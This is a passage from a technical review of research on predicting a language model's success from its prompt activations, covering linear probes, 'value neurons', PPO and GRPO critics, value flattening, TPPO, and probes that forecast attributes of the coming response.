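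However, the comparison changes both the vectors and the fitting method. A difference between two averages is less able to fit the quirks of trivia questions than a regression on 3,072 numbers, so it might transfer better whichever vectors it uses. Applying the difference of averages to the embeddings would separate the two explanations.

The probe could also succeed without the model having done any work on the answer. Among the birth years Mistral 7B got right, Charles Darwin's and Albert Einstein's had the highest scores, while the wrestler Yokozuna's was among the lowest-scoring of those it got wrong. A. A. Milne's also had a high score, although the model answered 1892 instead of 1882. The score seems to follow how familiar the person is, and familiarity is a good guide to whether a model knows a date, even before it has retrieved one.

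Some models answered "I don't know" to questions even though they were prompted to give a definite answer. These questions had lower scores than those they answered incorrectly, so Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that the probe also measures confidence. They counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when computing w. This would lower the scores of such questions, but doesn't by itself explain why they score lower than other questions the models got wrong.

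The trivia probe was close to useless on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems. The models solved only 11% to 44% of them, which suggests they answered without much written working. The directions computed from the smaller data sets were also mostly at right angles to one another (the pair for cities and notable people was one exception), so some of them probably capture features specific to one kind of question.

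### Human difficulty and the model's own success

A probe trained on mathematics problems does much better on mathematics than one trained on trivia. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested them on GSM8K. For six of seven model settings, the AUROC was between 0.69 and 0.73, often close to that of a probe trained on GSM8K. The activations therefore contain information about success in mathematics, but in a different direction from the one for trivia.

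Some of this information could just reflect how hard people find a problem. To test this, Lugoloobi and colleagues trained one set of probes to predict human difficulty and another to predict the model's own success rate. They used about 4,000 problems from the AMC, a competition for secondary school students, where each problem has a difficulty score estimated from the students' results. The table gives rank correlations, with two simpler predictors for comparison. Low, medium and high are settings for how long GPT-OSS-20B reasons before it answers.

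| Predictor | Human difficulty, all models | Own success, Qwen2.5-Math | Own success, GPT-OSS low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation probe | 0.83 to 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Words in the problem | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Number of words | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

The probes predict human difficulty far better than the models' own success. Part of the gap comes from noise in the success rates, which are based on 5 or 50 attempts, while the human scores are based on large numbers of students. But 50 attempts leave little sampling noise, and the Qwen correlations are still only 0.64, compared with 0.85 and 0.87 for human difficulty.

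The success probes capture more than how difficult a problem is for humans. At every reasoning setting, they predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. But Lugoloobi and colleagues had fitted the probes to that model's own results, which gave the probes an advantage.

The probes are accurate enough to be useful. On MATH, a router that used them to choose among five model settings solved 92.1% of problems for about $13, while always using GPT-OSS-20B at its high setting solved 92.0% for about $40.

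### Why longer reasoning seems to hide the signal

As GPT-OSS-20B reasons for longer, the rank correlation for its success rate falls from 0.58 to 0.40, and the AUROC for predicting whether a majority vote over five answers will be right falls from 0.78 to 0.64. Lugoloobi and colleagues conclude that extended reasoning makes success harder to read from the prompt's activations. One possible explanation is that the result depends more on what happens during the reasoning.

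One concern is that the model makes too few mistakes for a reliable test. The AUROCs of 0.78 and 0.64 are averages over MATH, GSM8K and AIME 2025, a competition with only 30 problems. The table shows these sets separately, along with the AMC problems, which the averages exclude. The failure counts follow from the reported success rates.

| Test set | Problems | Failures, low to high | AUROC, low | Medium | High |
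|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 670 to 400 | 0.848 | 0.842 | 0.855 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 132 to 74 | 0.767 | 0.660 | 0.680 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 18 to 2 | 0.731 | 0.600 | 0.375 |
| AMC | 2,975 | 1,181 to 485 | 0.793 | 0.735 | 0.691 |

AIME accounts for about four fifths of the fall in the average. At the high setting, the model failed only two AIME problems, which leaves 56 success–failure pairs. The probe ordered 21 of them correctly, for an AUROC of 0.375. Elsewhere, Lugoloobi and colleagues report 0.286 for the same model, setting and competition, or 16 pairs ordered correctly. Without AIME, the average falls only from 0.81 to 0.77, and the AUROC on MATH doesn't fall.

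The decline on AMC is harder to dismiss because the test set still contains hundreds of failures, but a shortage of failures in the training set could explain some of it. The probe was trained on only 640 AMC problems. If the model failed these as often as the test problems, they included about 250 failures at the low setting and 100 at the high one. The MATH probe still had about 480 training failures at the high setting.

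Labels from only five attempts are noisy, but all three settings used five, so the number of attempts can't explain the fall by itself. A related problem affects the rank correlation. When a model solves most problems every time, their measured success rates are tied, and no predictor can match the order of tied values. In the extreme case where the model solves each problem either always or never, a perfect ranking has a correlation of

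√(3q(1 − q))

where q is the share of problems it solves. On AMC this share rises from 60% to 84%, which lowers the maximum from 0.85 to 0.64, a drop of about a quarter. The actual correlation dropped by nearly a third. Real success rates include values between 0 and 1, so ties probably explain less than this calculation suggests, but they could still account for much of the fall.

Lugoloobi and colleagues propose that part of the signal remains in a form that a linear probe can't detect. At the high setting, a small neural network probe had an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the linear probe. This improvement also comes entirely from AIME, where the network scored 0.858. The network did worse than the linear probe on MATH (0.823 against 0.855) and GSM8K (0.610 against 0.680), and its rank correlation with success rates on AMC was only 0.11.

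As reasoning got longer, the predictor based on the words in the problem also became less accurate. Its correlation with success fell from 0.42 to 0.25, and its AUROC on AMC fell too. This predictor doesn't use activations, so the remaining failures must have become harder to predict from the text as well. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, longer reasoning barely changed the success rate (77% to 79%) or the probe's AUROC (0.71 to 0.69).

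One result supports the idea that reasoning itself matters. The probe for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write out long reasoning, reached an AUROC of only 0.739 on MATH, compared with 0.838 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. But the DeepSeek model solved about as many MATH problems as GPT-OSS-20B did at the medium setting, where the AUROC was 0.842. The effect may therefore depend on the model.

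In Lugoloobi and colleagues' results, greedy answers are easier to predict than majority votes for only one of three models, although they write that this is generally the case. For that model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the AUROC is 0.84 for greedy answers and 0.76 for majority votes. The two are almost equal for Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.79 and 0.80), and majority votes are easier to predict for Qwen2.5-1.5B (0.68 and 0.85). Even for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most of the difference comes from the small AIME set, where greedy decoding solved two problems. On MATH, the model's two AUROCs are 0.837 and 0.838.

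### Value neurons

A probe normally uses all of the thousands of coordinates in an activation vector. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, asked whether a few are enough to predict success. They call each coordinate a neuron, and the ones that best predict success "value neurons", after brain cells whose activity reflects the value of an option.

Their probe is a small neural network V that estimates the chance of success after every token. They trained it by temporal-difference learning, which compares each estimate with the next one. Write sₜ for the text after t response tokens, so that s₀ is the prompt alone and s_T the finished response. The errors are

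γV(sₜ) − V(sₜ₋₁) for each token, and r − V(s_T) at the end

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is a number just below 1. Training minimises the sum of the squared errors. If the estimates are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 and the answer is correct, the errors are about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and their squares add up to 0.11. Over many responses, this pushes the estimate at the prompt towards the average of the estimates that follow it.

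Xu and colleagues then ranked the coordinates by the total size of their weights in the probe and removed the lowest-ranked ones. The AUROC at the end of the prompt stayed about the same even after they removed 99% of the coordinates. A small set is therefore sufficient, though the removed coordinates could also contain the same signal.

The estimates were only moderately accurate. Across four models and two test sets, the average AUROC was 0.67, compared with 0.60 for the method of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues and 0.62 for question length. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length did better than the value neurons on both test sets. The 0.67 is for whichever degree of pruning worked best, so it is somewhat too high if Xu and colleagues chose the degree on the test questions. The probes used layers 2 to 4, and early layers predicted success poorly on trivia. The probes may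 mostly reflect simple properties of the question.

At the last token of the response, the AUROC was mostly above 0.8. But this result comes from a different set of problems, and by that point the activations can reflect the whole written solution. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the model can predict its success from the prompt alone.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model depends on the value neurons by setting the top 1% of them to zero in one layer of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo, a model trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. Accuracy on the MATH500 problems fell from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Zeroing random coordinates lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. The table shows accuracy in per cent after changes to layer 2. The last two columns show controls that zero coordinates with extremely large values ("massive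 activations") or coordinates that dominate comparisons between activation vectors ("rogue dimensions").

| Test set | Nothing zeroed | Value neurons | Massive activations | Rogue dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 75.2 | 37.0 | 76.0 | 65.8 |
| GSM8K | 93.0 | 52.8 | 91.6 | 81.6 |
| ARC (science questions) | 82.2 | 66.2 | 83.0 | 79.8 |
| PopQA (facts) | 42.6 | 46.2 | – | – |
| EntityQuestions (facts) | 27.2 | 24.2 | – | – |

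The value neurons clearly matter for solving these problems, but it is less clear that they matter because they encode expected reward. Damaging any coordinates that the model needs for reasoning would produce the same drop. Response length could also explain the contrast with factual questions. If the damage adds a 0.2% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a 10-token answer has a 98% chance of avoiding one, and a 500-token solution has only a 37% chance.

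Xu and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary. They warn that probes trained on different responses might select different coordinates, and that the selected coordinates may overlap with those whose activations are unusually large. The controls in the table reduce the second concern but don't eliminate it. About 44% of the top 1% of coordinates in the original Qwen-2.5-7B are also in the top 1% after reinforcement learning, far more than the 1% expected by chance. But the coordinates with large activations might also stay the same through such training.

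Temporal-difference errors have a counterpart in neuroscience, where dopamine cells respond when a reward is better or worse than expected. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, had already looked for such errors in Llama 3 70B while it solved reinforcement learning problems presented in its prompt. Xu and colleagues looked for "dopamine neurons" that track progress during a solution. They estimated the chance of success at the end of each paragraph by sampling several completions from that point, and trained a probe to predict the change from one paragraph to the next. The average rank correlation across layers was 0.28 when they kept only changes larger than 0.3, and 0.15 when they also included changes as small as 0.1.

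The dopamine probe was still useful for choosing between continuations. When three models wrote four versions of each paragraph and kept the one the probe scored highest, their average accuracy on MATH500 was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when they chose at random. This is evidence about progress during a response, not about what the model computes from the prompt alone.

### Does a model's own activations give better predictions?

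A probe on a model's activations may succeed by reading the question's topic and difficulty, which any capable model represents. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) separates this public information from privileged knowledge, meaning internal states specific to one model that help predict its correctness, such as whether it has retrieved a fact. It tests for privileged knowledge by training probes on one model's activations to predict another model's correctness. If a model has privileged knowledge, its own activations should predict its correctness better than another model's do.

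Such a test is weak when the two models succeed on the same questions. Suppose models A and B each solve 80% of the questions and get the same result on 95% of them. A probe that predicted A's results perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.92 for B's, without any information specific to B. The test can detect privileged knowledge only on the 5% of questions where the models' results differ.

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran a comparison of this kind in *Generalized Correctness Models*, using fine-tuned models instead of probes. They trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from a question alone, whether each of the two would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Neither model had a noticeable advantage in predicting itself, and the two reached accuracies of 77.6% and 78.2%.

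An advantage would be hard to detect from those accuracies, because Llama answered 78.3% of the questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate or better. A ranking measure such as AUROC would be a more sensitive test. Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns with other models and without training, and conclude that a record of past results matters more than self-knowledge. That fits the results for V0, which infers success from such a record.

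Studies disagree on whether models can predict their own behaviour more generally. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model trained on data about a second model predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models' explanations of their own behaviour were more useful for predicting it than other models' explanations were. Neither result concerns success or comes from probes on activations.

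Probes on a model's own activations usually predict success better than the words of the question do, but this doesn't establish that the activations contain an assessment available only to that model. On trivia, another network's embeddings also predicted success better than the words did.

### Open-ended responses

None of these probes predicts how a person or a reward model will score an open-ended response. Xu and colleagues come closest with IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions in ways a program can check, but they note that they did not test open-ended generation. Hasanaliyev and colleagues predict reward model scores for open-ended responses, but from an embedding computed without access to the responding model.

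A simple experiment would be to replace that embedding with the responding model's activations. The most informative version would use two responding models and predict the difference between their expected rewards, because the reward model's arbitrary constant then cancels. If each model's activations predicted this difference better than the embedding did, they would contain information about how well that model answers open-ended prompts.

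## Value estimates trained during reinforcement learning

Developers train critics to estimate expected reward, whereas probes test what a model's activations happen to contain. During reinforcement learning, a critic makes one estimate at the end of the prompt and another after every token of the response. The accuracy of the first estimate shows how well a large network can learn V(x), and the later estimates show how the prediction changes as the policy writes.

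### What a critic does in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) makes a token more likely if the response turned out better than expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. The expected reward comes from the critic, which reads the prompt and the response so far, sₜ, and outputs V̂(sₜ), an estimate of the average reward over all the ways the policy might finish the response. At s₀, which is the prompt alone, that average is V(x).

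Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, describe the usual setup for tasks with checkable answers. The only reward, r, comes at the end of the response, and the critic minimises the average squared error over the T positions at which the policy wrote a token:

(1/T) × Σₜ (V̂(sₜ) − r)²

Every position in a response has the same target, but different positions can have different values. If the policy solves a problem in 7 attempts out of 10, the target at the end of that prompt is 1 seven times and 0 three times. An estimate of c then has an average squared error of 0.7(1 − c)² + 0.3c², which is lowest at c = 0.7. Later in the response, the exact text rarely occurs twice, so the critic has to generalise from similar text.

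The advantage of a token is the amount by which the outcome beat the estimate made just before it:

Âₜ = r − V̂(sₜ)

Suppose the critic's estimate is 0.7 until the policy makes an arithmetic slip, and 0.2 afterwards. If the answer is wrong, the tokens up to and including the slip have an advantage of −0.7, and those after it −0.2. The correct opening gets the same penalty as the slip, but it also appears in successful attempts, where its advantage is +0.3. If seven of ten attempts succeed, the opening's positive and negative advantages cancel, because 7 × 0.3 = 3 × 0.7. PPO then adjusts each token's probability in proportion to its advantage, and removes the incentive to change it by more than a set fraction (20% in Wang and colleagues' experiments) in one round.

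This formula is a special case of generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the changes in the critic's estimate from one token to the next:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …, with δₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

At the last token, r replaces the next estimate. When λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and leave r − V̂(sₜ). When λ = 0, only the change to the next estimate counts, so a critic whose estimates barely change from token to token gives the policy almost nothing to learn from before the last token.

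### The group average in GRPO

A critic is often as large as the policy. For a policy with 7 billion parameters, the critic and the data needed to train it take up 112 gigabytes of memory, according to Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*. GRPO does without one. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives every token of response i the advantage

(rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

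If six of eight responses succeed, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each token gets an advantage of +0.58 in a successful response and −1.73 in a failed one. A related method, RLOO, compares each response's reward with the average of the others and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +0.29 and −0.86.

GRPO estimates V(x) from the mean reward of a group of sampled responses, without training a network to predict it, so it needs a new group each time the prompt comes up. With eight responses and a true success rate of 0.75, the standard error of this mean is about 0.15. GRPO also has no estimate for later positions, so it can't distinguish a correct opening from a later mistake in the same response. Subtracting the group mean, like subtracting a critic's estimate, makes the updates less noisy without changing the training objective.

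### How the value should change as the policy writes

The true value V(sₜ) is the average of V(sₜ₊₁) over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Any token that raises the value is therefore balanced by others that lower it. For pass/fail rewards and a fixed policy, Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to work out how far each token moves it:

logit V(sₜ₊₁) = logit V(sₜ) + log [P(token | sₜ, success) / P(token | sₜ, failure)]

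Here logit V is the log-odds, log[V/(1 − V)]. P(token | sₜ, success) is the share of successful responses continuing from sₜ in which this token comes next, and P(token | sₜ, failure) is the corresponding share of failed responses.

Suppose the value is 0.5, and the policy writes a token that comes next in 20% of successful responses and 10% of failed ones. The odds of success double from 1 to 2, so the value rises to 2/3. The policy writes this token 15% of the time. One of the other tokens comes next in 80% of successful responses and 90% of failed ones, so writing one of them lowers the value to 0.47 on average. The overall average is still 0.15 × 0.667 + 0.85 × 0.471 = 0.5. If the value were 0.9, a token twice as common in successful responses would raise it only to 0.95.

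The log-odds at any point in the response are the log-odds at the prompt plus the sum of these steps, one for each token since. A prompt with a value of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so whether later log-odds favor success or failure depends only on the tokens in the response.

The variance shows how much remains to be settled. A pass/fail outcome with success probability V(x) has variance V(x)(1 − V(x)). Because the true value doesn't drift on average, its changes at different tokens are uncorrelated, and their expected squares add up to exactly this variance:

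V(x)(1 − V(x)) = E[Σₜ (V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ))²]

with the last value equal to the outcome. At V(x) = 0.5 the total is 0.25, and the choice of token in the example accounts for about 0.005, or 2% of it. At V(x) = 0.95 the total is only 0.0475. This is the variance between responses that no estimate made at the prompt can explain, divided among the tokens that produce it.

### Checking critics against repeated continuations

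Researchers measure the value partway through a response by letting the policy finish it many times from that point and averaging the rewards. Kazemnejad and colleagues (2024) used 256 continuations per reasoning step to check PPO's critics on mathematics problems. Most steps hardly changed the chance of success. In one response, a single step provided the key idea, and the policy always reached the right answer after it.

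Wang and colleagues made similar measurements while training Qwen3-8B-Base with PPO. They took eight responses to each of 64 training problems and ran 128 continuations from each of nine points in every response, from 10% to 90% of its length. The measured value changed in 67.5% of the intervals between neighbouring points after 100 updates, and in 48.6% after 500. Two sets of 128 continuations seldom give exactly the same success rate by chance (about 5% of the time when the true rate is one half), so in most of the unchanged intervals the outcome was probably close to certain. The first measurement comes 10% of the way into the response, so we can't tell whether the prompt or the opening of the response had determined the outcome.

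Some steps in a response greatly change its measured chance of success. One response correctly derived sin²x = 0 in a special case, then gave x = 0 as the only solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992 after this step, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

Kazemnejad and colleagues had found the same weakness in a more systematic test. They sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave the highest estimate to the one with the highest measured value. For most of training, the critic for DeepSeekMath 7B did little better than chance, which is 20%. Its estimates were within 0.05 of the measured values at most 65% of the time, and the errors grew as the solution progressed. Yet the critics seemed well trained by the usual measure, explained variance, which was between 0.7 and 0.9.

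VinePPO, an alternative to PPO, drops the critic and estimates the value of each step as the average reward of nine continuations from it. Each round of training is up to five times slower, but the policies reached PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time PPO took, so the critics' errors were slowing PPO's training.

### Value flattening

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this failure "value flattening" in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*. They measured values at 19 points in each of 64 responses by a Qwen3-4B-Base policy trained on mathematics, sampling 128 to 256 continuations from each point. The measured values often jumped from one point to the next, while most changes in the critic's estimates were close to zero. In a simple maze game, a critic's estimates also became smoother and less accurate as the maze got larger, so the problem isn't limited to language.

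One possible cause is in the loss. Write vₜ for the critic's estimate at position t and v̄ for the average estimate over the response. Since vₜ − r = (v̄ − r) + (vₜ − v̄), squaring and averaging over positions gives

(1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − r)² = (v̄ − r)² + (1/T) Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²

The cross term disappears because the deviations from v̄ sum to zero. The last term is the variance of the estimates within the response, so the loss penalises any variation. If a response succeeds and its estimates are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is 0.25 + 0.087 = 0.337. Three estimates of 0.5 have the same average but a loss of only 0.25, even if 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9 were the true values.

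This penalty can't fully explain the flattening, because the average squared error over many responses is still lowest when every estimate equals the true value. Suppose the value is 0.5 in the first half of a response and then moves to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. A critic that follows the change has an average squared error of 0.25 in the first half and 0.09 in the second, or 0.17 overall, while one that stays at 0.5 has an average of 0.25 throughout. Flattening is therefore more likely to come from how a critic learns from limited data than from the loss it is trained to minimize.

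Li and colleagues point to a second cause of this kind. Neighbouring positions share almost all their text, so they produce similar activations and similar updates to the critic's weights. Thousands of near-identical updates towards the same target may make the critic's estimates more alike.

They apply the loss at only three positions, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through the response, plus one at 95% in long responses. After subtracting each response's average, the squared error at the three main positions was 36%, 11% and 21% lower than with a standard critic. The policy's average accuracy on seven mathematics tests rose from 37.6% to 45.6%, but for the larger Qwen3-8B-Base it rose only from 48.5% to 50.5%.

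Choosing three positions at random gave 36.6%, slightly worse than standard PPO. This variant also limits the variance penalty to three estimates, so the spacing of the positions or their coverage of later text must matter too. The improved critic has no direct training on V(x), because none of its chosen positions is the end of the prompt.

### Predicting the direction of change

Wang and colleagues tested whether the critic gets the direction of changes in value right, which it could do even if it underestimated their size. They compared the sign of each change in the critic's estimate with the sign of the measured change. The standard critic agreed 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. Measurement noise can explain part of the disagreement, because it can flip the sign of a measured change when the true change is small. But noise alone pulls agreement towards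 50%, so it doesn't explain agreement below that.

TPPO builds the log-odds identity into the critic. The critic outputs one number at the end of the prompt and one after each response token, adds up the numbers so far, and converts the total into a probability. It trains on only the final outcome, without measured values. To test the design separately from its effects on the policy, Wang and colleagues kept the policy fixed and trained three critics. The table shows how often each critic got the direction of change right.

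| Critic | Loss | All measured changes | Changes above one standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Squared error | 50.5% | 51.2% |
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 50.7% | 51.1% |
| TPPO | Cross-entropy | 52.7% | 53.9% |

TPPO beats the standard critic with the same loss by only two to three percentage points. During full training, its lead over standard PPO reached 6.8 points, but more because the standard critic got worse than because TPPO improved.

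The policies improved much more. TPPO's average accuracy on mathematics was 7.0 points higher than PPO's for Qwen3-4B-Base and 8.4 points higher for Qwen3-8B-Base. Small improvements at each token might add up over a long training run, but other features of the design may also have helped. For example, TPPO's advantages had the correct sign 15 to 20 points more often than PPO's at the last four checkpoints. With rewards of 0 and 1, r − V̂(sₜ) is positive after every success and negative after every failure as long as the estimate stays between 0 and 1. TPPO keeps the estimate in that range by converting it to a probability, whereas a standard critic can output any number. Part of the gain in correct signs may therefore come from the restricted range rather than from following the value more closely.

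TPPO's estimate at the prompt contains almost no information. The starting log-odds had a mean of −0.027 and a standard deviation of 0.005, so the critic began nearly every response with an estimate of about 49%. The same output layer produces both the starting value and the per-token changes, which are typically around 0.002, and this probably keeps the starting value small too. The critic can still use information about the prompt, but it has to add it gradually over hundreds of tokens. A version with separate output layers had more varied starting estimates, mostly between 24% and 36%, but its training was less stable. A critic can therefore be useful for PPO without a good estimate of V(x).

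### Why critics separate prompts better than steps

A critic can have high explained variance and still choose between reasoning steps with near-chance accuracy when most of the variance lies between prompts. Suppose half of all prompts have a value of 0.9 and half have 0.1, and each step moves the value up or down by 0.05. The variance between prompts is 0.16, and the variance due to steps is 0.0025. A critic that knows only the prompt's value explains 98% of the total variance but has no information about which step is better.

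Training also gives the critic more information about prompts than about steps. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, the policy answered every question 64 times, so the critic was trained on 64 outcomes for each prompt. A partial solution usually appears only once, with a single outcome of 0 or 1. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest critics do better early in a response because they can rely on memorization there. That fits the V0 experiments, where trained critics did little better than chance on unseen problems.

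Li and colleagues also found that, as training went on, the standard critic got better at distinguishing successful responses from failed ones, while its estimates varied less within each response. To compare responses, they averaged the critic's estimates over each whole response, so the result partly reflects text written after the prompt.

Increasing a critic's size alone doesn't seem to make its estimates more accurate. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to estimate the success of partial solutions by one fixed policy, Qwen3-8B-Base. The errors were about the same at every size and varied considerably between training runs that differed only in random seed. Critics that wrote out their reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10 had lower errors and improved more with size. Shan and colleagues suspect that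 a single forward pass allows too little computation for some of these estimates.

GPT-5 also estimated the values poorly when it had too little information about the policy, the model whose solutions it was judging. Shan and colleagues therefore tell their critic the policy's size and average success rate, and ask it to infer the policy's ability from the partial solution.

### Separate critics and shared networks

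A critic's success shows that a network can learn to estimate expected reward, but not that the policy itself contains that estimate. The critic is typically a separate network, according to Kazemnejad and colleagues. Developers often start from a copy of the policy or from the reward model, and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. Training then changes the critic's weights, so the critic may learn to represent information that the policy's activations never contained. The policy also has no access to the critic's output while generating a response.

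In other designs, the policy and the critic share most of their layers, and an extra output layer, called a value head, produces the critic's estimate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the value head's formula as w·h + b, a weighted sum of the final activations plus a constant, which is also the formula for a linear probe. How much we can learn about the policy from a value head depends on whether training the head also changes the shared layers.

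The value head in *How Much, Then Where* (2026) is a small network that reads the policy's last-layer activations just before the policy acts. Training the head doesn't change the layers below it, so, like the probe behind the "value neurons", the head can use only information the activations already contain.

Liang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SAPO*, let both kinds of training change the same network. They reserve two entries in the vocabulary, w⁺ and w⁻, and calculate the value from the scores that the network gives them immediately before a response:

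V̂(s) = R_max × (score of w⁺ − score of w⁻) / τ

where R_max and τ are fixed scaling factors. On text-based household tasks and a simulated shopping site, SAPO matched the success rate of PPO with a separate critic and needed 24.8% less peak memory. The network therefore computes a usable estimate before it starts writing, but only because the developers trained it to. The policy can't write the reserved entries, so their scores don't directly affect which tokens it picks. Liang and colleagues also mention two earlier designs that share layers: Hydra-PPO, which adds separate trainable parts for the policy and the critic to a frozen network, and POISE, which trains a small probe on the policy's activations.

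These designs use task success as the reward. Zhang, Hong and Yu (2025), in *Streaming Looking Ahead with Token-level Self-reward*, instead estimated a reward model's scores for open-ended responses. They gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a reward channel, which is a narrow second set of layers that runs beside the policy's own. At each layer and token, the channel combines its own activations with the policy's, and after every token it estimates the final score. In one version, they kept the policy frozen, and the channel, with 35.7 million parameters, estimated the reward better than a 50.3-million-parameter add-on that read only the policy's top layer. Much of the useful information may therefore be easier to read from the policy's earlier layers.

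When the frozen model used these estimates to choose between short continuations, it beat its own greedy responses 79.7% of the time, according to the same reward model that had labelled the training data. However, the channel was trained on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a Bradley–Terry loss on the average estimate over each response. Adding a constant to every estimate for a prompt doesn't change this loss, so the channel had to learn which responses were better, but its output at the end of the prompt did not have to match V(x).

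## What the prompt's activations reveal about the coming response

A rater scores the text of a response, so one way to estimate the score in advance is to forecast attributes of the text. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes to forecast six attributes of a response, such as its length, from the model's activations. The forecasts beat chance for all six, and Dong and colleagues conclude that language models plan parts of their responses as soon as they have read the prompt.

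They define a model as planning an attribute of its response whenever a probe can predict that attribute from the prompt's activations with non-trivial accuracy. This is weaker than the usual sense of planning, which also requires the representation of a later word or goal to help produce that word or goal.

### Six attributes

The experiments used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2 families) and their base versions, which were not trained to follow instructions. All of the models used greedy decoding.

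| Attribute | Task for the model | Target for the probe | Sources of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general question | Number of tokens, up to 1,000 | UltraChat, AlpacaEval |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a mathematics problem in numbered steps | Number of steps, up to 8 | GSM8K, MATH |
| Story character | Continue a story with one sentence that introduces an animal | Which of the model's four most frequent animals | TinyStories, ROCStories |
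| Multiple-choice answer | Explain in one short sentence, then choose | Which of five options | CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA |
| Correctness | Analyse a question, then choose an option | Whether the choice is right | MedMCQA, ARC-Challenge |
| Factual stance | Discuss a statement in one short sentence, then support or doubt it | Whether the stance fits the facts | CREAK, FEVER |

The last two targets are both forms of correctness, so these tasks resemble the correctness probes of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. For factual stance, the label is 1 if the model supports a true statement or doubts a false one, so the probe predicts whether the model will be right rather than which side it will take.

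Each probe was a neural network with one hidden layer that read activations from one layer of the model. Dong and colleagues tried every layer and eleven probe sizes. They present the scores in charts, without a table. For the chat models, the predicted lengths and step counts are close to the actual ones. For the base models, the correlations are weaker but still positive. On the other four tasks, probes on both kinds of model beat random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time for the animals, 20% for the multiple-choice answers and 50% for the last two.

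Small probes were enough, since accuracy stopped improving at about 8 hidden units for correctness and stance, 16 for length and steps, and 32 for animals and answers. The best layers were the middle ones for length and steps, later ones for animals and answers, and nearly any after the first few for correctness and stance.

A probe trained on one source of prompts also worked on the other source for the same task, for example when trained on GSM8K and tested on MATH. Accuracy fell, but the correlations for length and steps stayed strong and the other scores stayed above chance.

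Dong and colleagues tested probes for response length and story characters on chat models from four families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Within each family, the probes did better on larger models, but a larger model from one family did not always beat a smaller one from another. The trend within families could mean that larger models encode more about their coming responses. But larger models also have longer activation vectors, which give a probe more inputs. And because each probe predicted its own model's responses, larger models' responses may simply be easier to predict.

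### Probes partway through the response

Dong and colleagues took activations from the end of the prompt, but to get more examples, they also cut responses off several tokens before the animal, the answer or the end, and took activations from those points. In one example, a story about a car continues with the car cruising down a highway and meeting a chatty parrot. Once the text reaches "chatty", a parrot is already more likely than a squirrel. The main scores may therefore overstate what a probe can predict from the prompt alone.

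Dong and colleagues got cleaner evidence from a separate test, in which they applied their probes for story characters and correctness at evenly spaced points from the start of the response onwards. Probe accuracy was high at the start, lower in the middle, and high again near the end. They propose that the model first forms an overview of the response, then works mainly on generating each token, and that near the end the text already written makes the outcome clear.

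The dip could also come from the probes' training data. If the extra examples cluster near the end of the response, the probes were trained on few activations from the middle. A dip also would not mean that the model had lost the information, because it can still attend to the activations at the end of the prompt when it processes later tokens.

In these tasks, the story and the explanation before a multiple-choice answer are each one sentence long, so the animal or the answer often comes only ten or twenty words after the prompt.

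### From attributes to scores

Suppose that a rater gives refusals an average score of 1 and full answers an average of 6. If a probe puts the chance of a refusal at 80%, the expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2. In general, for any attribute a,

V(x) = Σₐ P(a | x) × E[r | x, a]

so a forecast of the attribute helps to the extent that the average score differs between its values. When the rater is a correctness check, correctness is the reward, and no further step is needed. For open-ended responses, the gain depends on how strongly the rater reacts to attributes that a probe can forecast.

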